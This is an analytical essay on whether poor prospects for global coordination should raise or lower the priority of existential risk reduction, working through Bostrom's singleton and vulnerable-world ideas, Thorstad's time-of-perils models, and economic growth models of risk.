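# Prospects for Global Coordination and the Priority of Existential Risk Reduction

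## The question and the terms it needs

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of what it could have become. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers, several of them at Oxford, have argued that reducing such risks should come before most other ways of helping the world, because such a catastrophe would destroy humanity's future. Many of these dangers, such as nuclear war or a race to build a new weapon, are hard for one country to remove alone. How much anyone can do about them therefore seems to depend on politics, particularly on whether the world's main powers will ever restrain themselves together, by treaty or under a common government.

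If governments never coordinate to reduce existential risk, one could reasonably conclude that work on reducing it is more urgent, since the danger will stay high and governments won't deal with it. One could also reasonably conclude that the work is less worthwhile, since campaigning for a treaty that nobody will sign is wasted effort, and a humanity that survives this century without learning to cooperate may well meet with catastrophe in the next.

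This topic combines two questions that are easily confused. The first is how much weight existential risk reduction should get against other goals, such as curing disease or ending poverty. The second is how to divide effort within existential risk reduction, for instance between arms-control diplomacy and a search for dangerous asteroids. News about the prospects for coordination can change the answer to one question without changing the answer to the other. For example, a donor who lost all faith in treaties might move all their diplomacy funding to the asteroid search and none of it to poverty relief.

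### What counts as an existential risk

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it could bring an early end to intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently damage that life's prospects of developing well. He sorts these risks into four classes. The first is human extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach "technological maturity", his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In the third, flawed realization, they reach it, but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the value they could have achieved. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, they reach it with good prospects but later lose them permanently.

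Of Bostrom's classes of existential risk, only extinction requires that everybody die. The others matter to a question about politics because his examples of them include both too little coordination and too much. Stagnation would include a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and flawed realization would include a humanity that splinters into competing factions just as it reaches maturity and can never reunite.

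### From treaties to a singleton

Global coordination means any arrangement by which the world's main powers jointly restrain or direct their conduct. The loosest kind is a treaty, under which states make promises to one another but keep their own governments and armies. Assadi (2025), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, cites the successful campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that states can sometimes coordinate without a ruler above them. He also points out that the usual tools for enforcing treaties are mild. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has no military force. It helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from a country it finds building a bomb in breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

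A more demanding arrangement is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate powers coordinate well enough to stop dangerous competition without a world government. Assadi models it on a small case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of fishing licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, spaced so that no boat spoiled another's catch. They drew lots for starting spots, and each boat then moved along by one spot a day. The fishers did the monitoring and enforcement themselves. The example shows that a shared resource can survive without an outside enforcer. It is much weaker evidence about great powers, because they cannot see into each other's laboratories the way a fisher can see another boat in his spot.

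Assadi defines a world government as a political authority with a monopoly on legitimate force over the whole world. This is the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state without the restriction to a particular territory. Assadi admits that the border between world government and strong multilateral coordination is blurry. He is not sure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely bound the former colonies, and a similar worldwide confederation would be just as hard to classify.

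The broadest term is "singleton", which Bostrom borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

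A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could have both powers, but so could things that nobody would ordinarily call a government. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten, and a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, so that everyone eventually benefits from joining. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count those cultures and their shared values together as an agency too. A singleton does not have to be centralised in daily life, since it could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, much as a liberal democracy does. On his account, all these examples share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Conversely, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of it.

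Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it is more likely true than not. His main evidence is the long trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. He adds that better surveillance could make a singleton easier to build, and that one group might gain a decisive technological lead and keep everyone else from catching up. But he notes that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make a singleton less likely.

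The trend is real, but it is weak evidence of where it will end. Assadi describes the same trend but notes that no single state has ever ruled the whole world, so all of history so far has been a history of competing entities. Because the hypothesis includes the word "eventually", someone can accept it and still expect no effective coordination for several centuries, the period that matters most to a person deciding what to do now. A singleton that arose by conquest would also confirm the hypothesis, even if no state had agreed to anything.

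### Expected value and the comparison of causes

Arguments for putting existential risk first usually rely on expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has the same expected value as saving a hundred lives for certain.

Bostrom applies this to the future of humanity with deliberately cautious numbers. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10<sup>16</sup> people could live lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of losing all those lives by one millionth of one percentage point (a change of 10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, or a hundred times the value of a million lives. Calculations like this lead him to a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok",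 which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The calculation assumes that value adds up across lives, and that a life counts the same no matter when someone lives it or whether that person exists yet. Many philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions. Bostrom presents them as simplifications, and he grants that very small probabilities raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning. More important here, the calculation implicitly assumes that preventing a catastrophe today secures the full billion years humanity could last, though humanity might still be destroyed sooner. Bostrom says that anyone estimating the gain must also estimate the chance of later ruin. He suspects that this chance is low once a civilization reaches technological maturity in good shape, partly because it might have had to solve its coordination problems to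 get there.

Expected value says what to compare but gives little help in comparing whole fields of work. For that, many people who try to do the most good with limited money use a test with three factors: scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, gives a quantitative version and calls tractability "solvability". Scale is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve, and neglectedness depends on how few resources the problem already gets. The forum essay *Against neglectedness*, which argues that the last factor gets too much weight, sets the three out as ratios. Written in full, they are:

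good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The middle terms cancel, so the product is the good that one more person would do. Suppose solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem, and 100 people already work on it. One more person adds a hundredth of a doubling, and so contributes about 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 units.

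The test scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving 10% of it, so pursuing a major treaty with a small chance of success can in principle compete with steady progress on something smaller. 80,000 Hours also warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Global coordination is one of the broadest problems, so it may score worse than a particular agreement within it would.

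### Where the prospects enter the calculation

The odds that states will coordinate enter this arithmetic only through their effects on four other quantities. These effects do not all go in the same direction, so both reactions to the puzzle can be reasonable. People who have thought about the matter hold roughly four views, which differ largely over which quantity matters most.

**The level of later risk.** Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that reducing the risk of extinction soon has especially high expected value if that risk is high now and very low for most of the time afterwards. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calculates that if every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, the whole expected future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life. At 0.1%,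 it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. If coordination is what would lower later risk, then the better its prospects, the more survival now is worth. This is the first view, and it depends on humanity being in what writers call a time of perils, a dangerous period that ends if humanity lives through it. Thorstad doubts that humanity is in one.

A single country can reduce some dangers without anyone else's agreement. Bostrom remarks that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet. Avoiding an arms race, however, may require every state to take part, and a single defector could undo the benefit. So if states fail to coordinate, the dangers that one country can handle may shrink while the others remain. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he stresses that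 these figures depend heavily on subjective judgement.

The second view, that coordination should itself be the first priority, builds on this point. *Existential Risk* (Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, 2017), a report on diplomacy and governance, calls for creative solutions to collective action problems and for greater international capacity. The forum post *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two x risks* argues that better cooperation on artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics could by itself remove a significant portion of the existential risk of the next hundred years. The view holds only if a large risk remains and extra effort would make coordination more likely.

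**The difference that added effort makes.** This is tractability, and it is easy to confuse with the odds of success. A treaty may be very likely and yet gain nothing from another campaigner, because governments were going to sign it anyway; *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two x risks* lists that possibility among the likeliest reasons why its own cause might deserve less priority. A treaty may also be so unlikely that another campaigner changes nothing. (Feasibility, in the political theorists' sense of whether people would succeed if they tried, is a separate matter again.)

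The third view, that poor prospects for coordination should change the methods of existential risk reduction but not its priority, rests mainly on tractability. Poor prospects can lower the return on diplomacy without changing the return on asteroid defence. They may also raise the value of additional work, because states that do not cooperate tend to underfund safety. Each country pays the full cost of its own efforts but receives only a small part of the benefit. A world government would only partly solve this problem because, as Bostrom notes, even a world state would capture only the benefits to people now alive, and most of those who stand to gain are not yet born.

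**The quality of the future that survives.** A future can be long and still disappointing. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe already covers drastic and permanent losses, so including them here would count them twice, but many lesser losses don't meet that definition. Assadi worries about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win their fights with hunter-gatherers and spread across nearly the whole world, although the early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced.

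Assadi thinks that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could in principle prevent a repetition. A strong defensive advantage means that defence is so much easier than attack that a society can safely ignore its competitors. On this reasoning, poor prospects for coordination make the future somewhat less worth saving, unless defence turns out to be this easy.

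The fourth view also concerns the odds of a world government, but its holders think higher odds increase existential risk, because such a government could become a tyranny that nobody can remove. *Crucial questions for longtermists*, an overview of open problems from the research group Convergence Analysis, asks whether moves towards world government would raise the risk of totalitarianism, by how much, and whether they would reduce other risks. People who hold the fourth view expect the added risk of totalitarianism to outweigh any reduction in other risks, so they see the failure of states to unite as partly a protection.

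## The view that better prospects make surviving this century worth more

On the first view, getting through this century is worth more if coordination will make later centuries safe, so better prospects for coordination should make existential risk reduction a higher priority. Similarly, curing a patient does more good if the patient will then live for fifty years than if they will die of something else next month.

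Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Thomas Adamczewski built a model that expresses this view mathematically, and Thorstad extended it. The model shows how much the value of surviving this century depends on what happens after the present danger, though it does not include politics.

### A danger that never passes

The simplest version makes three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. And every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The chance of surviving the first century is (1 − r), the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on, which gives:

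expected value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that some effort cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, and those two add up to v/r. The effort is therefore worth:

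fr × v/r = fv

The gain does not depend on the level of risk. If r is 20%, a 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it, but the future being protected is shorter by the same factor. Even eliminating all existential risk for a century would gain only v, the value of one extra century of human life.

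This is awkward for people who think both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The work is still worthwhile, since a gain of 0.1v is equivalent to ten years of life for the whole human population, and some reasons for reducing risk don't rest on the far future. But its value is on a similar scale to that of curing diseases and ending poverty, so it has to compete with them.

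Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the larger claim. Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people will live in them and live better. If value grows in proportion to time, the effort to cut risk is worth fv/r. If value grows with the square of time, the effort is worth fv(2 − r)/r<sup>2</sup>. With a 20% risk (r) and a 10% cut (f), the effort is worth 0.5v under the first formula and 4.5v under the second. The second formula gives nearly 50,000v when the risk is 0.2%, so the value at 20% is small because the risk is high.

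The effort might instead last for several centuries, as with the international institutions Thorstad imagines. If they prevented every catastrophe for three hundred years and then collapsed, they would be worth 3v. If risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by 10%, to 18%, would be worth about 0.56v, and cutting it by 90%, to 2%, would be worth 45v. The first two returns are modest for institutions more durable than any state has built. Of these examples, only the large, permanent cut in risk produces a large return.

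### A danger that passes

In the time of perils model, risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, the post-peril risk r<sub>l</sub>. Write V<sub>SAFE</sub> for the value of a future that starts at the lower level. By the same sum as before, it equals v(1 − r<sub>l</sub>)/r<sub>l</sub>. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup>V<sub>SAFE</sub>

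The first term is the value gained within the dangerous centuries, which hardly matters because it can never exceed fv. The second is the value gained by reaching safety. Here fr is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and V<sub>SAFE</sub> is the value humanity gets if it reaches safety.

If r = 20%, f = 10%, N = 2 and the post-peril risk is 0.01% per century, then V<sub>SAFE</sub> is 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999v. The first term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or about 0.04v, and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999, or about 160v. The effort is therefore worth about 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the world were permanently dangerous.

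The result is fragile, as other values for the length of the danger and the risk afterwards show:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(In the penultimate draft of Thorstad (2023), *High risk, low reward*, the prose attaches the figure of 160v to a post-peril risk of 0.1%. The formula gives 16v there.)

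The paper illustrates the right-hand side of the table with a comparison. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, with a long life to follow, should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a whole year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have. The first view therefore depends on coordination coming soon. If every century before a world state forms carries a 20% risk, a world state that forms in two centuries could make the effort to survive this century worth 160v, but one that forms around the year 4000 would make it worth at most about 3v. A world state that forms around the year 7000 adds almost nothing.

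### Adding the odds of coordination

Thorstad's papers have no variable for the prospects of coordination, so the one that follows is an addition for illustration. Let c be the chance that coordination brings about the fall in risk from the worked example, and suppose that otherwise risk stays at 20% for good. The value of the same 10% cut is then:

c × 160v + (1 − c) × 0.1v

This is about 80v at c = 50%, about 1.7v at c = 1%, and 0.1v at c = 0. These figures show the first view in its strongest form. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of coordination from 50% to 1% should lower the value they place on reducing this century's risk by a factor of nearly 50. If they lower their estimate from 50% to zero, the factor is 800.

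Even at c = 1%, though, about 94% of the value comes from the 1% chance that states coordinate. There is a separate dispute about whether such a small chance should be given so much weight. Until it is settled, a low c does not automatically mean that existential risk is no longer the top priority.

How well coordination works also matters as much as how likely it is. If coordination were certain but lowered risk only to 1% per century, the effort would be worth 1.6v, slightly less than if coordination had a 1% chance of happening but would lower risk to 0.01%. An arrangement that halves the danger of nuclear war but does nothing about engineered pandemics is not the kind of coordination the first view requires, however likely it is.

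Better prospects may also lower the risk in the present century, leaving less to gain from reducing it. If states are already becoming more cooperative, r might be 10% instead of 20%. With certain safety after two centuries, the same proportional cut is then worth 90v instead of 160v. The first view is strongest when coordination is likely to come, but too late to deal with the dangers of the next few decades.

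Extra effort matters only in the cases where humanity would otherwise have perished, so c should be the chance of later coordination in a world that has only just escaped disaster. That chance could well be lower than the chance for surviving worlds in general, because states were probably cooperating badly in these cases. But a narrow escape might also frighten governments into cooperating, and the formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

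### How long the danger and the remedy last

The model counts time in centuries, but few policies last exactly that long. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written by Muñoz Morán and published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, presents a version that runs in years. In this version, risk can stay constant, fall after a single time of perils, return for a second dangerous period, or decline gradually. The paper also varies how value grows and how long the effect of an effort lasts (its persistence).

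In one of his cases, which resembles the example above, annual risk is 0.2229% for a hundred years, which makes the risk over the century 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now. If annual risk stayed at 0.2229% permanently, the same effort would be worth about 2.5 years.

His wider comparison uses a much smaller effort, which removes a ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. If every year has the same value, this effort is about 18 times as valuable in a time of perils as under constant risk. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space, the effort is about 160,000 times as valuable. So the prospects for coordination should matter far more to someone who expects a vast future than to someone who expects the world to stay roughly its present size.

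On his default settings, a second dangerous period removes only about a fifth of the value. This mildly supports the first view, since it suggests that coordination could break down once and recover without ruining the case. But if every year has the same value, the five-year effort is only about 5% more valuable when risk declines gradually than when it stays constant. That figure depends heavily on how quickly he assumes the risk declines.

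In the time of perils case, again with constant value, lengthening the effect from five years to fifty makes the effort ten times as valuable. Lengthening it from fifty years to five hundred only slightly more than doubles the value, since most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán suspects that effects rarely last more than fifty years, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have done the same thing a little later. This is compatible with the first view, on which today's efforts need to last only until something more durable takes over, which may be coordination.

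He warns that very little data exists to fit such a model to, and that nobody should put much confidence in a particular figure. The comparisons between cases are more useful than the figures, but they also depend on settings he chose.

### Whether a richer world would buy its safety

All of this assumes that risk falls. One economic argument for expecting this is that safety is a luxury, which societies buy more of as they get richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner posted an early version of the argument, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), to an online forum and later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

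In the original model, society divides its workers and its research between making consumer goods and making safety. Risk rises with the amount of consumption and falls with the amount of safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, simplify this to a single choice. Technology sets the most that the world could consume, A. A planner decides what fraction of it, x, people actually consume, and gives up the rest to make the world safer, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. The chance of catastrophe at each moment is:

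δ = δ̄A<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>

Here δ̄ is a scale constant, α measures how fast better technology raises the danger, and β measures how fast giving up consumption lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society that froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety would become safer over time.

While the world is poor, the planner gives up no consumption, because every extra bit matters a great deal and life is not yet very comfortable. Risk rises along with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, extra consumption adds little and people have more to lose, so the planner starts to give up a growing share of what the world could consume, and risk starts to fall. Economists call a rise and fall like this a Kuznets curve, a term they have often applied to pollution.

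Whether risk falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is above 1, total risk over all future time is finite and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several empirical studies in support of a value above 1. Their main simulation sets γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's risk at about 0.1% a year. Risk then peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

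The planner doesn't have to be perfectly altruistic. The one in the simulation discounts the future at 2% a year, so it gives very little weight to people a thousand years from now. However, it decides for the whole world and counts everyone's safety.

That assumes coordination, but each government decides for its own country, and most of the benefit of its restraint goes to foreigners. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted by another reader in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's post, objected that treating policy as one global decision is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". By the same logic, he argued, the world would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in war, and there would be no arsenals. Shulman thinks that if states had solved the problems of conflict and cost-sharing, and understood the dangers, they could plainly have both very low risk and high consumption. If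 they hadn't, getting richer wouldn't help much, because fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on dangerous weapons at any level of wealth.

Thorstad makes a similar objection about policy, and also objects that Aschenbrenner's original model tied risk to consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model meets this second objection, and it largely does, since it lets risk rise directly with technology. The objection about policy remains, because they assume optimal policy and say that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusion that faster growth makes long-term survival more likely. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe the result with the same exception, in which humanity spends more on safety as it sees the danger unless something such as a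 lack of coordination prevents it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have continued to revise *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the December 2025 abstract, they argue that once risky technology exists, some technological growth is typically safer than none. Their argument still relies in part on a planner who becomes more willing to pay for safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how fast AI development should go, cites a January 2026 version of the paper.

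A recent draft paper, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), tries to do without the planner by modelling teams that compete to build powerful AI. If racing makes the teams richer, they eventually stop, which partly supports Aschenbrenner's idea. But they often choose less safety than a planner would, and they do better when they trust each other or when one team has a large lead. So wealth can help without coordination, though less reliably than with it.

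The growth model supports the first view by giving a worked-out reason to expect the danger to pass, provided that the world can act roughly as one.

### How much safety unity could bring

Thorstad argues that even a united humanity would not reduce risk enough. He is responding to Ord, who suggests that humanity might grow out of its dangerous adolescence by acquiring "civilizational virtues" such as patience and unity. A united humanity would weigh a catastrophe by its effect on everyone, whereas a single nation weighs it by its effect on its own people. But Thorstad says that many nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, and at least two contain more than 15%. Uniting them could multiply the number of people whose interests count by at most twenty, and so make risk reduction at most twenty times as important to whoever decides. Risk would have to fall by a factor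 of two thousand to get from 20% to the 0.01% in the worked example.

The population figures are too high. Only India and China have more than 5% of the world's population. The United States has about 4% and Russia less than 2%, so for Russia the factor would be more than fifty. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because fifty is still far below two thousand.

A bigger difficulty is that the factor of twenty measures how much a government cares, while the model requires an estimate of how far risk would fall. If the two were proportional, unity would lower risk from 20% to 1%, and the effort in the example would be worth 1.6v, as Thorstad's pessimism suggests. But they may not be proportional, and the growth model provides a way to check.

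If twenty blocs of equal size replaced the planner and each counted only its own people, each would bear the full cost of its own restraint but contribute only a twentieth of the world's safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not run this case, but their formulas and simulation settings allow a rough calculation. The blocs would start paying for safety a little over a century later than the planner. By then technology would be much more dangerous, and annual risk would peak at about 1.6%, compared with less than 0.2% under the planner. The chance of lasting survival would fall from 65% to about 2%.

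In that model, a twentyfold difference in what decision-makers care about makes nearly the whole difference between survival and extinction, because delay compounds. Decision-makers who care less start acting later and from a worse position, and their world stays in danger for longer. The model is crude, and other settings would give different numbers, but it shows that a difference can't be dismissed just because it is "only twentyfold".

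Although it includes the larger constituency, Thorstad's calculation also leaves out the end of arms races, which Shulman thought most important. A country may care very much about safety and still build a dangerous weapon, because its rival might build one first and holding back alone seems more dangerous. That reason to build would disappear if both countries were part of one political order and didn't fear each other, but more concern for safety on each side would not remove it.

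The argument also leaves out unilateral recklessness. Suppose, again only for illustration, that twenty powers can each destroy the world, and that each has an independent 1% chance per century of doing so through bad judgement. Together they create a risk of about 18%. If a single authority, no wiser than any of them, made the decision instead, the risk would be 1%. If it also cared twenty times as much and cut the remaining risk in proportion, the risk would be 0.05%, and the effort in the worked example would be worth around 30v. Unity would help most with dangers that depend on the most careless party, which economists call weakest-link problems.

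However, some dangers don't come from rivalry between governments. A terrorist with an engineered virus would still threaten a united world, although that world could police its laboratories more consistently. A single world authority could also make an enormous mistake, with nobody outside its reach to limit the damage. Unity wouldn't make governments patient either. Thorstad doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more concerned for the distant future than they are, and the same doubt applies to a world government.

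So the twentyfold figure limits one of the ways in which unity could reduce risk, and limits even that less than it seems to. It gives no good reason to think that coordination couldn't bring risk very low. But the first view needs a positive reason to think that coordination could bring risk down to something like one in ten thousand per century and keep it there for thousands of centuries. Shulman's argument shows that rivalry raises risk, but nobody has shown that the risk remaining without rivalry would be that small.

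### Ways out that do not need a treaty

The illustration with c assumed that risk stays at 20% forever without coordination. If something else could end the danger, the prospects for coordination matter less.

Space settlement is the most familiar candidate, since a disaster on one planet might spare the others. Thorstad replies that it mainly protects against natural dangers, which are a small part of the total risk. Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at one in ten thousand over the next century, and the risk from all causes at one in six. Settlers on Mars would be well protected against an asteroid that hit the Earth, but much less so against the misuse of biotechnology or a hostile AI.

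The other candidate is an AI system, either under human control or sharing human aims, that might become powerful enough to manage every other danger. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and it could arise without any agreement between states. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. That is reasonable, but it leaves his case against unity without a response to the most complete kind of unity anyone has proposed.

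In a report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard lists 18 premises that a strong version of the argument might need, including that AI developers can build systems that stay aligned with human aims indefinitely, that such systems can deal with all other existential risks, and that no malicious person ever controls one. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the argument would have about a 0.6% chance of being right. At 50% each, the chance would be less than one in 200,000.

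Bernard cautions that these figures mean little. The premises are related, so if one is true, others probably are too, and some may not be necessary. Multiplying a long list of probabilities also makes almost anything look unlikely. But he thinks it reasonable to give this version of the argument a low probability, possibly below 1%. Several of the premises are also about politics. He suggests that competition could push companies to release unsafe systems, and that having AI stop people from using biological weapons might require more surveillance than the public would accept. Reaching safety through AI may therefore require some coordination.

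Still, these values change considerably if there is even a modest chance of reducing the risk without coordination. Suppose there is an independent 10% chance that something else brings the same fall in risk after two centuries. The effort in the worked example is then worth about 16v even with no hope of coordination, up from 0.1v. A fall in c from 50% to 1% reduces its value from about 88v to about 17.5v, a factor of five instead of nearly fifty. Someone who expects technology to end the danger without a political settlement therefore has much less reason to change how highly they rank existential risk when the prospects for diplomacy worsen.

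## The view that global coordination should be the first priority

People who hold the second view want to raise the chance of global coordination, rather than just estimate it as people who hold the first view do. They expect new dangers for as long as people keep inventing things. An agreement about one weapon does nothing about the next, and if humanity negotiates separately and hurriedly over each danger, it will eventually be too slow. So they want the main powers to build a standing capacity to act together, and they would prioritize that over work on any particular danger.

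The worked example supports this view if the chance of coordination is below about 40%, because adding one percentage point to that chance is then worth more than a 10% cut in this century's risk. With the same figures for risk, the future is worth about 6,400v if coordination comes after two centuries and 4v if it never does. Each added point is therefore worth about 64v, whether the chance starts at 1% or at 50%, so pessimism about politics doesn't make political progress less valuable. It does make the 10% cut less valuable, since the cut is worth 80v if the chance of coordination is 50% but only 1.7v if it is 1%.

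The comparison says nothing about what a percentage point costs. It also assumes that coordination would make the world extremely safe.

### Safety that lasts

Toby Ord calls the goal existential security in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. *What is existential security?*, a forum post that quotes the book at length, gives his definition as a place "where existential risk is low and stays low". Ord thinks reaching it requires getting out of immediate danger, which he compares to fighting the latest fire, and building lasting safeguards, which he compares to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. He expects the safeguards to include major changes to institutions.

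A low risk is not enough if it never falls further. At 1% a century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already survived. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the risks of all future centuries would add up to only ten percentage points, and humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The forum post adds that the risk could also stop falling once it was tiny. One chance in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

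The starting level of risk also matters. If risk began at 20% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be only about 12%. Institutions that improve slowly would probably not save a world that starts in great danger, so Ord's goal is a reason to build them, but not to build them first. He says the two kinds of work can go on in parallel. He also suggests that the supply of new dangers may be limited, since humanity may one day reach a technological ceiling. In that case, the capacity for global coordination would have to last until then, but perhaps not forever.

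### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) gives the fullest argument that new technology will demand such a capacity. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy.

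Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues not to publish, but to persuade them he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the knowledge further. If the United States had banned nuclear physics, students left idle would have guessed why, and foreign scientists would have found the secret anyway. Governments might eventually have confiscated the world's glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

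The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
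- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where states think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many of them pursue money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. He chose this threshold because disasters of that size would already justify drastic measures. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential risk, but doesn't argue for it. So a reader could accept the hypothesis and still doubt that stronger global governance is the best way to prevent extinction.

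He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The long run of white and grey balls is some evidence that black ones are rare, but it is weak evidence about future technology, because few earlier inventions gave anyone the power to devastate the whole world.

Researchers can often tell in advance which lines of work look dangerous. Bostrom allows for this in his urn metaphor by imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. But he thinks this policy mainly provides more time, and would not solve the problem if destroying things stays easier than protecting them.

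Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Very effective policing in every state |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the enemy cannot answer | Global governance |
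| 2b | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance, with ordinary regulation inside each state |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that converts the planet into a strange form of matter | Neither remedy directly, though more caution might help |

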